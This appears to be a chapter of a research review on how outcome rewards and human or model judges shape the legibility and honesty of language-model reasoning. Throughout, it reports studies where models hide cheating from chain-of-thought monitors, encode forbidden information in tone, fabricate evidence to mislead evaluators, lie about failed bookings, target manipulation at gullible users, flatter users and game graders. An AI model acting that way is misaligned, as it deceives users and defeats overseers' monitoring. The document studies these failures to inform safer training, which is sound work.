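Developers can also reward reasoning for being informative. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain how added information, such as a suggested answer or a reason to perform badly, affected their responses. The models learned by imitating explanations from a copy of the same model that had extra guidance, by reinforcement learning with AI judges, or from a guided copy's feedback on their own attempts. All three methods generally raised monitorability.

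They also showed that the usual monitorability score can be too high. In the earlier example, where a hint raised the share of B answers from 20% to 80%, the monitor flagged 24 of the 80 B answers in every 100 attempts with the hint. The score is 40% on the assumption that the hint caused 60 of those answers and that all 24 flags fell on them. But 20 of the flags could have fallen on attempts that would have answered B anyway, leaving 4 out of 60, or about 7%. The choice between the upper and lower figures affects some conclusions about training. For one model and type of hint, the score rose by 12.45 points using the upper figure but fell by 6.22 using the lower.

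Training on explanations of this kind requires developers to decide in advance what influences a model should disclose. The alternative in Anwar and colleagues' information-theory paper rewards mutual information, a measure of how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already does. For attempt *i* out of *n* at the same question, the reward is based on

ln *P*(*a*ᵢ | *c*ᵢ) − ln[(1/*n*) Σₖ *P*(*a*ᵢ | *c*ₖ)],

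with an adjustment for the length of the output. Suppose there are four attempts, and an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning from the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If all four chains of thought make the output equally likely, the reward is zero. Nobody has to label bad behaviour, and the reward doesn't depend on any particular monitor that the model could learn to fool.

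The team tested the mutual-information reward on three tasks with exploitable checkers: a coding task with two visible tests, maths problems where any negative answer passed, and translation of theorems into the formal language Lean, where an empty statement passed if it compiled. With the task reward alone, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply on maths and Lean. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks. Adding the mutual-information reward as well kept accuracy high, although the effect was weaker on Lean.

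A separate AI judge rated how fully the final models' reasoning covered the steps to the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Reward | Coding | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and satisfying the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, satisfying the monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Readability ratings were close to 4 throughout. When the model had to satisfy the monitor, coverage rose on coding and maths even though the model was getting better at deceiving the monitor, so reasoning can evidently look more complete while concealing more.

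A model could raise the mutual-information reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues told a larger model that the grader favoured predictable answers, the share of chains of thought containing the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. But the measured information rose only slightly. Repeating the answer adds little to the reward if the answer was already predictable from the model's other attempts.

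A private code could also make outputs predictable to the model but not to anyone else. In later work on training for monitorability, the team therefore penalised changes in the outputs that follow a given chain of thought, so that existing text would tend to keep its meaning. They applied this method, with no reward for correct code, to a coding model that had learned to cheat and hide its cheating.

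| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Attempts with correct code | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Honest attempts wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Rewarding the model only for longer reasoning, until it reached about the same average length, raised the monitor's detection rate to just 3.9%. The code improved mostly because the model wrote different chains of thought, since the original model already tended to write correct code after reasoning of that kind. The model could therefore already produce legible reasoning that led to honest solutions, but its earlier training had made such reasoning rare. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating, and Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would survive further training.

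## Experiments in which a person or model judges the outcome

Essays, business plans and advice have no answer key, so developers often ask a person or another model to judge them and use the verdict as the outcome reward. A model can get a high reward by doing good work or by persuading the judge that bad work is good.

### Which tricks survive training

Suppose a judge passes all correct work and catches 80% of ordinary mistakes. A model that tries honestly and solves 20% of the problems passes 36% of the time: 20% for correct answers, plus 16% for mistakes the judge misses. If the model instead gives a wrong answer with an obvious trick, such as a plea for leniency, it passes 10% of the time. With a subtle trick, such as an invented quotation, it passes 70% of the time. If a more careful judge catches 95% of ordinary mistakes, 98% of obvious tricks and 80% of subtle ones, the pass rates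 fall to 24% for honest attempts, 2% for obvious tricks and 20% for subtle ones.

| | Honest attempt passes | Obvious trick passes | Subtle trick passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems (model solves 90%) | 92% | 10% | 70% |
| Hard problems (model solves 20%) | 36% | 10% | 70% |
| Hard problems, more careful judge | 24% | 2% | 20% |
| Hard problems, perfect judge | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The obvious trick never earns more reward on average than an honest attempt. The subtle trick does so only in the second row, where the problems are hard and the judge is easily fooled. Suppose a model starts with 90% honest attempts, 9% obvious tricks and 1% subtle ones. On the hard problems, ten rounds of proportional reweighting raise the subtle tricks to about 90% of attempts and nearly eliminate the obvious ones. On the easy problems, both kinds of trick nearly disappear. With the first judge, subtle tricks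 earn more than honest attempts only if the model solves fewer than 62.5% of the problems. With the more careful judge, that threshold falls to about 16%.

In Sober's terms, this is selection *for* escaping the judge's notice. In most of the experiments so far, opacity was a by-product of selection for something else. But a trick only has to escape the notice of the judge that gives the reward, so the model may still describe it openly in its reasoning.

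*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves when training increases sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. The paper models training as multiplying the probability of each response by e^(*kr*), where *r* is the response's reward and *k* measures how strongly training optimises for reward, and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with e^(*kr*) among the original model's responses.

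When *k* is small, whether training makes agreement more common depends only on whether agreeing responses earn more on average. When *k* is large, rare high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose responses that correct the user always earn 1, and responses that agree earn 0 nine times in ten and 5 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. At *k* = 0.1, training makes agreement less common. At *k* = 1, it makes agreement much more common, because the few responses that earn 5 outweigh all the others. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers has a similar effect without training.

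Shapira and colleagues trace the advantage of agreeing with the user to the people who rate the answers. If raters favour agreement, a reward model trained on their ratings will too. The effect is weakest when the model rarely agrees with false beliefs before training, since training then has few such answers to reinforce.

### Wrong answers that people accept

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model trains on the predictions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this teaches models to fool people.

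In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a story and a question about it, chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. The team trained this model with two different rewards. One came from a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other from a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the other task, a model of similar size wrote programs and earned reward for passing the two simplest of a problem's tests. The team used the simplest tests because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly rely on a few simple tests of their own.

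The team then paid 35 evaluators to check the story answers, allowing three minutes per answer, and 10 students to check the programs, allowing ten minutes per program. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
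|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved outputs more often after training, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of problems can't explain the increase. Careless evaluation doesn't explain it either, at least for the programs, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540).

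Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory. After training, they were more consistent, and the fabricated evidence in them was more convincing. The model's incorrect programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on running their own tests, which the programs often passed.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded the model for answering the story questions correctly and for writing programs that passed every test. Correctness improved. Accurate grading also removed most of the incentive to persuade evaluators, who accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the imperfect rewards. Their confidence became better calibrated on the programs. On the stories, the model's arguments were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure, because the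 reward didn't depend on how well the model explained itself.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) tried to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them off after fewer than 500. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward models did not receive the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. In their own runs of the original code, the model ended up choosing the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

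They then repeated the story experiment with general preferences as the reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model whose context window could hold it, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

This result and the original one both fit the table of success rates. When neither the model nor the judge can read the story, the model can only guess and the judge can't catch wrong guesses, so an honest attempt has no advantage over a persuasive one. With the full story, the model could earn more by finding the right answer. The original team replied that judges with limited information are a realistic part of human evaluation. That fairly describes people judging work far beyond their expertise, but developers would not normally train a model on questions about a document it can't read.

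A further run by Chandna and colleagues complicates this explanation. They kept the newer model but restored the shortened stories and the uninformed judge. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as it had in their reproduction of the original experiment, so that fall must have depended partly on the older model or on some other change. They didn't show any outputs to people, so they couldn't measure whether the arguments in this run became more persuasive.

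They didn't retrain the model on the programming task, where the problems were less severe. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. That limit favours dense code, so it could explain some of the loss of readability even if confusing the evaluators brought no advantage. But if the control run had the same limits, they can't explain why evaluators judged its programs so much better.

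### When the judge is another model

Replacing people with a stronger automatic judge doesn't necessarily help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the large model gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. Some of the smaller judges scored answers immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then used each judge's scores to train other models to answer users' requests.

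When models were trained with judges that scored immediately, their reward kept rising, but their scores from the reference judge eventually fell. With judges that reasoned first, the reference judge's scores rose too, because the models had learned to produce outputs that deceived both judges. One model with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. The judges' instructions already contained a rule against outputs designed to win high scores.

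A person would probably have noticed that these outputs didn't do what users had asked. The better judges had caught the simpler tricks, so the tricks that survived could fool much stronger models. Testing a trained model with a judge similar to the one that trained it has this drawback because the two judges may share weaknesses. The prover-verifier games described earlier are designed to avoid this by retraining the judge on each new set of tricks.

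### Learning which users to mislead

Paid evaluators usually reveal little about themselves to the model, so it can learn only tricks that work on most of them. Users reveal much more. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The four settings were conversations about personal problems, help with bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions.

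Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings. In the booking setting, the tool returned an error that users couldn't see, and users tended to give bad ratings if the model told them about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted to hear that these were fine.

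Most real users would not reward such encouragement, so the team ran versions of that setting in which only some users did. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified these users from details in the conversation, even when those details didn't directly describe them as gullible.

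A calculation shows why targeting develops. Suppose encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 90% of susceptible users and 10% of others, while good advice gets one from 30% of susceptible users and 70% of others. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone good advice gets a thumbs-up 69.2% of the time, encouraging everyone gets 11.6%, and encouraging only the susceptible users while giving the rest good advice gets 70.4%. Targeting therefore gains 1.2 percentage points overall but 60 points in conversations with susceptible users, and a model that can recognise those conversations will change its behaviour in them.

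An average over all users therefore hides the problem. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and they showed no difference for the model trained with a user population that was 2% susceptible. Adding safety training data did little to reduce the behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on those tests.

Filtering had mixed results. The team used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking at all, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The filter acted as a second judge, and the model learned a strategy that both the user and the filter missed.

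The training did not include written reasoning, but the researchers asked a trained model to reason in a private scratchpad before answering. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, which would mislead an overseer looking for the real reason. But it also often wrote that it was willing to deceive users for their own good, so anyone who read the scratchpad could see some of the manipulation.

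Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers admit that the setting with risky choices was unrealistic, because the simulated users always had a good experience if they took the risk. The results show what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are.

### Satisfied users and bad purchases

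Later experiments found the same pattern in a shopping assistant. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues gave the assistant details of three products, while a simulated customer could see at most their prices and had to ask about everything else. Another language model rated the conversation as a customer would. When it rated the conversation straight afterwards, customer satisfaction rose throughout training, but the measured value of the purchases fell until the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

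The team then delayed the rating until the rater had seen a simulation of what happened after the purchase. This raised both satisfaction and the value of the purchases. The customer's rating was still the reward, so the harm had come from asking for it before the customer could know whether the advice was good. In an online study, people also got more useful advice from the assistant trained this way than from the one trained on immediate ratings, and they were more satisfied with it.

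In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues measured how often an AI assistant that advised customers claimed that a product had the feature they wanted. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Training had mostly weakened the link between what the model believed and what it told customers. Its answers to multiple-choice questions about its beliefs suggested that it hadn't become much more confused about the products.

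### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company started to withdraw the update four days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

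OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a reward that combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. An update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small change in weights could do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.6 higher on user ratings. The frank answer scores 0.04 higher overall if user ratings make up 20% of the total, but the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher if they make up 30%. This can happen even if nobody intends to reward flattery and each signal looks sensible by itself.

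OpenAI's checks before release also missed the sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reaction.

The episode confirms that rewarding users' approval can cause problems in a real product, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and thought the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. The flattery was also easy to see. The table of success rates is based on the assumption that a judge rejects any trick it recognises, but people may enjoy a compliment they know is exaggerated, so manipulation may survive training even when they notice it.

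### Accurate results and opaque methods

All these failures depend on a judge who can mistake a good impression for a good result. If the result were measured perfectly, persuasion would earn no reward. But any method that got better results would still earn reward, even if nobody could understand it.

When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, its move 37 in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. The rules of Go determine the winner exactly, so AlphaGo couldn't gain anything by impressing a judge. It played the move because the move helped it win. Playing moves that experts don't understand is harmless in Go, but in a task with an imperfect measure of success, people may be unable to tell a brilliant move from one that exploits the measure.

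Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes much of the reward for such plans. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the reward that follows it. If *r*ᵢ is the reward at step *i* of a task with *T* steps, training favours actions with a high

*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*_T.

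MONA drops everything after the first term and replaces it with an overseer's approval *A*ᵢ, so training favours actions with a high

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. A clever plan that the overseer can't follow gets no extra approval, even if it would have worked, so the approval does not lead training to favour it.

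The team tested this on a two-step loan task. A model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then approved or rejected the loan based only on the rewritten text. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision every time, but whether income exceeded expenses predicted it only 70% of the time.

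With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's decisions became more accurate than they could have been without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably even though her income barely exceeded her expenses, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had "very little disposable income". The model's performance fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities but kept the original correct decisions, which showed that nationality determined its decisions.

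With MONA, the model received the same rewards, but the first step got no credit for the accuracy of the second. Suppose a coded summary leads to the right decision every time and an honest one 70% of the time, and neither triggers the monitor. Ordinary training gives the coded summary 1 point and the honest one 0.7 on average. MONA gives both 0, so the code has no advantage. In the experiment, the model's decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality, and swapping nationalities made no difference.

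The reward for the final decision was accurate, so training selected for an opaque strategy without any error in judging the result. But one experiment suggests that the reward favoured conveying nationality, not concealing it. The team had mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so mentioning nationality earned extra reward, yet the model still conveyed it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think this model already tended not to mention nationality before training, which would also fit the silence of the model that learned to favour Canadian applicants.

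### What foresight costs

MONA works only if the overseer's approval is independent of later results. In another version of the loan experiment, the team based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary. The hidden code returned, because summaries that conveyed nationality helped the copy make better decisions. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes a range of ways to construct approval, in which the protection may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes, until MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

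Like other process rewards that depend on foresight, MONA can miss good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a move like AlphaGo's would be difficult or impossible to learn with it. They recommend the method only for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, because they think better monitoring is enough for current ones. Lower measured reward doesn't always mean worse performance. In a coding experiment where the model wrote some of the tests for its own programs, MONA earned less reward than ordinary training but produced better programs, because ordinary training had taught the model to write tests that were too easy.

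Byrnes, in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, expects the method to have very large drawbacks for advanced systems. It would train a model only to make its next step look good to an auditor, whether or not the step advances the project. If the step depends on everything the model has learned so far, the auditor might have to redo much of the project to see the step's value. Byrnes also points out that the training still gives the model an incentive to manipulate the auditor within each step. The model's explanations could gradually become more elaborate and turn into disinformation wherever the auditor can't check them. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy or any other trick that works in a single step.

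| Reward | Can persuading the judge pay? | Can a method nobody can follow pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's impression of the finished work | Yes | Yes, if it makes a better impression |
| Perfect measure of the result | No | Yes, if it gets better results |
| Overseer's approval of each step, before its results (MONA) | Yes, within a step | Only through that step's own reward |

Showing judges the outcome and hiding it from them are opposite remedies, and each exposes the model to the pressure that the other removes. The shopping assistant became more honest once the rater knew how each purchase had turned out, but in the loan task, approval based on how decisions turned out brought back the hidden code. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval and deal with single-step tricks separately, by helping overseers evaluate each step. That also requires steps small enough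 to evaluate. A shopping recommendation may already be small enough, but a week of an AI agent's work on a large program is not.

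## What the written reasoning of production models shows

Most of the controlled experiments used small models and short training runs. Companies train commercial models for much longer and on many more kinds of task, so a slow loss of legibility should be easier to see in those models. But companies rarely publish a model's full reasoning, and they usually combine outcome reward with other kinds of training. The most useful cases are the few where a developer has described both the odd text and the training that came before it.

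### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the closest thing to a pure case of outcome reward. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, without first showing the model examples of good reasoning. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and for a layout that kept the reasoning separate from the answer. The model became much better at maths, but its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek blamed the mixing on the starting model, which had learned mainly from text in those two languages.

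DeepSeek first fine-tuned R1, the version meant for general use, on thousands of readable chains of thought. During reinforcement learning, it also rewarded language consistency, measured as the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language.

DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without it, the model mixed languages in its reasoning steadily more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, maths scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly lower.

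The selection claim predicts that restoring legibility will reduce performance, and this is one of the few cases where a developer has reported such a drop. But the drop was small and appeared only in coding, and it may have occurred because a second goal slowed learning. The reward also measures language rather than clarity, so a muddled argument entirely in English scores higher than a clear one with a few Chinese connecting words. Without the reward, language mixing increased steadily, which fits drift at least as well as selection.

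### The vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has stranger reasoning than any other well-known model. Words such as "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow" and "marinade" turn up where they make no apparent sense, sometimes many times in a row. The essay *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* (2026) quotes the line "they soared parted illusions overshadow marinade illusions".

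o3 uses these words often. In 2025, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and several colleagues compared o3's reasoning with ordinary web text from 2017. They found that "overshadow" was up to about 60,000 times as common in o3's reasoning. The odd words were more common when o3 answered graduate-level science questions than when it took tests of scheming, so the strange scenarios in those tests can't be the main cause.

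The timing suggests that outcome reward is not responsible for all of this. Schoen, who has read o3's reasoning from several stages of training, reports that the heavy repetition came mostly from safety training, after the reinforcement learning that taught o3 to solve problems. In safety training, OpenAI had the model imitate chosen examples of reasoning about safety rules. Schoen was surprised that this stage increased the repetition, since training on well-behaved examples might be expected to make the text tidier.

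A less conspicuous problem in the reasoning from before safety training was that the meaning of some words shifted. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya compared versions of o3 saved during its capabilities training. The model seldom used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" early on, but later it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whatever was grading or monitoring it from outside the task. In a story about a water treatment plant, for example, "the watchers" might mean a grading program rather than the plant's inspectors.

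"Marinade illusions" is easy to spot, but "watchers" is harder because the sentence around it looks normal. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found such terms only after reading a great deal by hand. GPT-5 later showed something similar. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed its tests to other organisations, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with safety or testing. In five tests of scheming, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

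These shifts in meaning happened during capabilities training, before anyone tried to make o3's reasoning safer. They are the best evidence from a large model that legibility can decay under this kind of training, but it is less clear that they are pure drift. Over the same period, o3 reasoned more and more about how its work would be graded, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call "metagaming". In one test, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think metagaming may be broadly useful for earning reward, in which case long training could select for it.

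If so, a model that reasons about its grader in every task needs a word for it, but any word would do. In Sober's terms, there could be selection *for* reasoning about the grader and selection *of* the word "watchers". Replacing "watchers" with "the grader" would then not lower the model's reward once it had adapted to the change. The reward would explain why the model writes so much about grading, and drift would explain why it uses words that others don't recognise.

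### Later OpenAI models

Language mixing reappeared in a coding model in early 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, reports Apollo Research's finding that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script. The figure was 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2.

Apollo found that the foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English sentence around them, but were also more common when the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops. The words may therefore carry some content in some passages and result from a malfunction in others. The rise is large in relative terms, but more than 99% of the tokens were still in Latin script, and a monitor that reads several languages could follow many of the rest. The numbers for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 also show that mixing doesn't always increase from one model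 to the next.

By September 2026 the main problem had become short or missing reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors learned less from Astra's chain of thought than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of this gap came from Astra's shorter or missing reasoning, and it largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of the same length. The rest came mostly from how Astra described what it was doing. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to present a workaround as normal tidying of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rule. On some health questions, a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on medical grounds that seemed independent of that opinion.

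The reasoning in these cases is readable. It would score high on legibility and low on coverage, the two measures proposed in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside ordinary text about something else. The invented language that many people feared in 2024 had not appeared in the company's strongest public model of that month, but omitted and euphemistic reasons had become more common.

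### Is o3 the rule or the exception?

In 2026 Schoen debated two pseudonymous writers, nostalgebraist and 1a3orn, about what these observations imply for outcome reward in general. Schoen holds that word meanings shift by default when developers reward outcomes and do nothing to prevent it. Schoen therefore thinks a developer whose model reasons in clean, conventional English has probably put some pressure on the reasoning, and that researchers should suspect this even if the developer hasn't said so.

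One piece of evidence for this view is o3, whose vocabulary had shifted before safety training. Another is R1-Zero, from an unrelated developer, DeepSeek, which found the result bad enough to need countermeasures. Schoen also cites the loss of accuracy in Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier games as a reason to doubt that legibility has no downside. Similarly, people's private notes become hard for others to read, and languages change when their speakers are isolated.

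Schoen's claim is roughly that a model's written reasoning resembles private notes. Each abbreviation made sense to the writer at the time, but a stranger can't be sure what half of the notes mean. That would be enough to make the reasoning poor evidence of what a model intends. The claim does not predict a new alien language, and Schoen objects when others argue against it as if it did.

nostalgebraist replies that o3 is the exception. Having read reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and several other families, nostalgebraist finds nothing nearly as strange as o3, even in models that are more capable or probably had more reinforcement learning. If o3's style were the default, some other company with a simple recipe and no interest in legibility should have ended up with it by accident. R1-Zero came close to being that recipe, and in nostalgebraist's judgement it is much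 easier to read than o3 was even before safety training.

On this view, success at the task puts little constraint on the style of the reasoning, which depends instead on accidents of the training setup and on how the model wrote at the start. The writer claims only that there is little evidence about what makes reasoning more or less legible, not that clean English is the default.

1a3orn makes a related argument from a close reading of DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers used both a length penalty and a language-consistency reward. On long logic puzzles, the model drops verbs and spaces and occasionally uses Chinese words. Much of this shorthand saves no tokens, although it looks like the start of a compressed language. In one puzzle about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", but each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. When 1a3orn wrote out a 92-token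 passage of this shorthand in full words, it came to 89 tokens.

V3.2's shorthand is not as brief as it should be if training had selected it for brevity, so 1a3orn thinks the model is imitating how people write when they hurry. Its Chinese sometimes contains a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, which supports this view. People make that mistake when they type Chinese phonetically, and since the model doesn't type, it probably learned the mistake from human text. This is good evidence about where V3.2's shorthand came from, but it doesn't help much to explain o3's "watchers", which don't look like hurried notes.

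1a3orn also warns against counting the same evidence more than once. OpenAI may have started its GPT-5 models from o3's reasoning, and they could have inherited its strange words. The strange words in o3 and GPT-5 would then count as a single observation.

Despite the tone of their exchange, the two sides agree that o3's repeated phrases are probably useless, and that a developer could probably remove most odd text without losing much performance. The strongest form of the selection claim would imply that strong reasoning requires unreadable text, and neither side thinks so. They disagree about the drift claim, partly over how much drift counts as significant. Schoen would say that a model that calls its grader "the watchers" has drifted, while 1a3orn would say it has picked up some jargon, less than children could invent in a few minutes.

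### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude

Claude was at first an awkward case for Schoen's view, because its reasoning was consistently readable and Anthropic had said little about how it got that way. In October 2025 a commenter on 1a3orn's *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025) suspected that Anthropic was rewarding legible reasoning, because Claude's looked unusually normal. Another noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had not said whether they trained against the chain of thought, while OpenAI had said that it didn't.

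Anthropic later said that it had applied reinforcement learning directly to the reasoning of its earlier models and stopped with Claude 4.5. It still fine-tuned the newer models on chains of thought from the older ones. nostalgebraist saw this as support for the idea that the starting point matters, because the newer models began with a readable style and kept it through reinforcement learning that no longer rewarded it.

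Anthropic then disclosed that it had mistakenly let graders see the chain of thought in some training episodes for several recent models, reportedly about 8% of episodes for one model. The graders had no instructions on how to use it, but they may still have given higher scores to attempts whose reasoning looked sensible. Schoen took this as confirmation, since models with clean reasoning had again turned out to have been trained with some pressure on that reasoning.

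That is a real success for a view that gave people reason to be suspicious in advance. However, the disclosures don't show that the pressure caused the clean style. If a newer Claude learned its style from an older model whose reasoning Anthropic had graded, then "a good starting point" and "pressure on the reasoning" describe the same history. Seeing whether the style lasts once the pressure stops would distinguish the two views, but the accidental grading spoiled the best available test.

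Training a model's reasoning directly doesn't always make it more readable. OpenAI trained o3 on examples of good reasoning, which produced more gibberish. OpenAI also accidentally graded chains of thought in some of its training runs. It published evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) mostly agrees with its analysis. So we can't safely infer from the readability of a model's reasoning whether the developer trained that reasoning directly.

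The opposite suspicion calls for the same caution. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* speculates that OpenAI punished o3 for reasoning openly about cheating, and that the model learned its odd style to avoid detection. A commenter replies that OpenAI had been publicly wary of such training since 2024, and that safety fine-tuning is a more likely cause. The commenter adds that *Monitoring Monitorability* found o3 about as monitorable as comparable models, and more monitorable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though Claude's reasoning is easier to read. If o3 had learned to hide its intentions, it should have been less monitorable.

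### What would count against each view

nostalgebraist's main complaint is that Schoen's view seems compatible with anything. An unreadable model confirms it, and a readable one must have had countermeasures that nobody can see. The complaint is fair as long as training stays secret, but the claim can be tested. It would be in trouble if a developer ran a long course of outcome-only training, documented that nothing had rewarded, filtered or edited the reasoning at any stage, and found that the words kept their ordinary meanings. The starting model would also have to be free of polished reasoning from an earlier, supervised model.

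The view that outcome reward only permits opaque strategies would be weakened if the same shifts in meaning appeared in several unrelated model families, each with a readable starting point and well-tested training code. A developer could also start several runs from different readable models. If all of them drifted by a similar amount, the starting point could not be the main explanation. R1-Zero is the closest to such a test so far, and its result partly supports both views, because its reasoning deteriorated but never became as strange as o3's.

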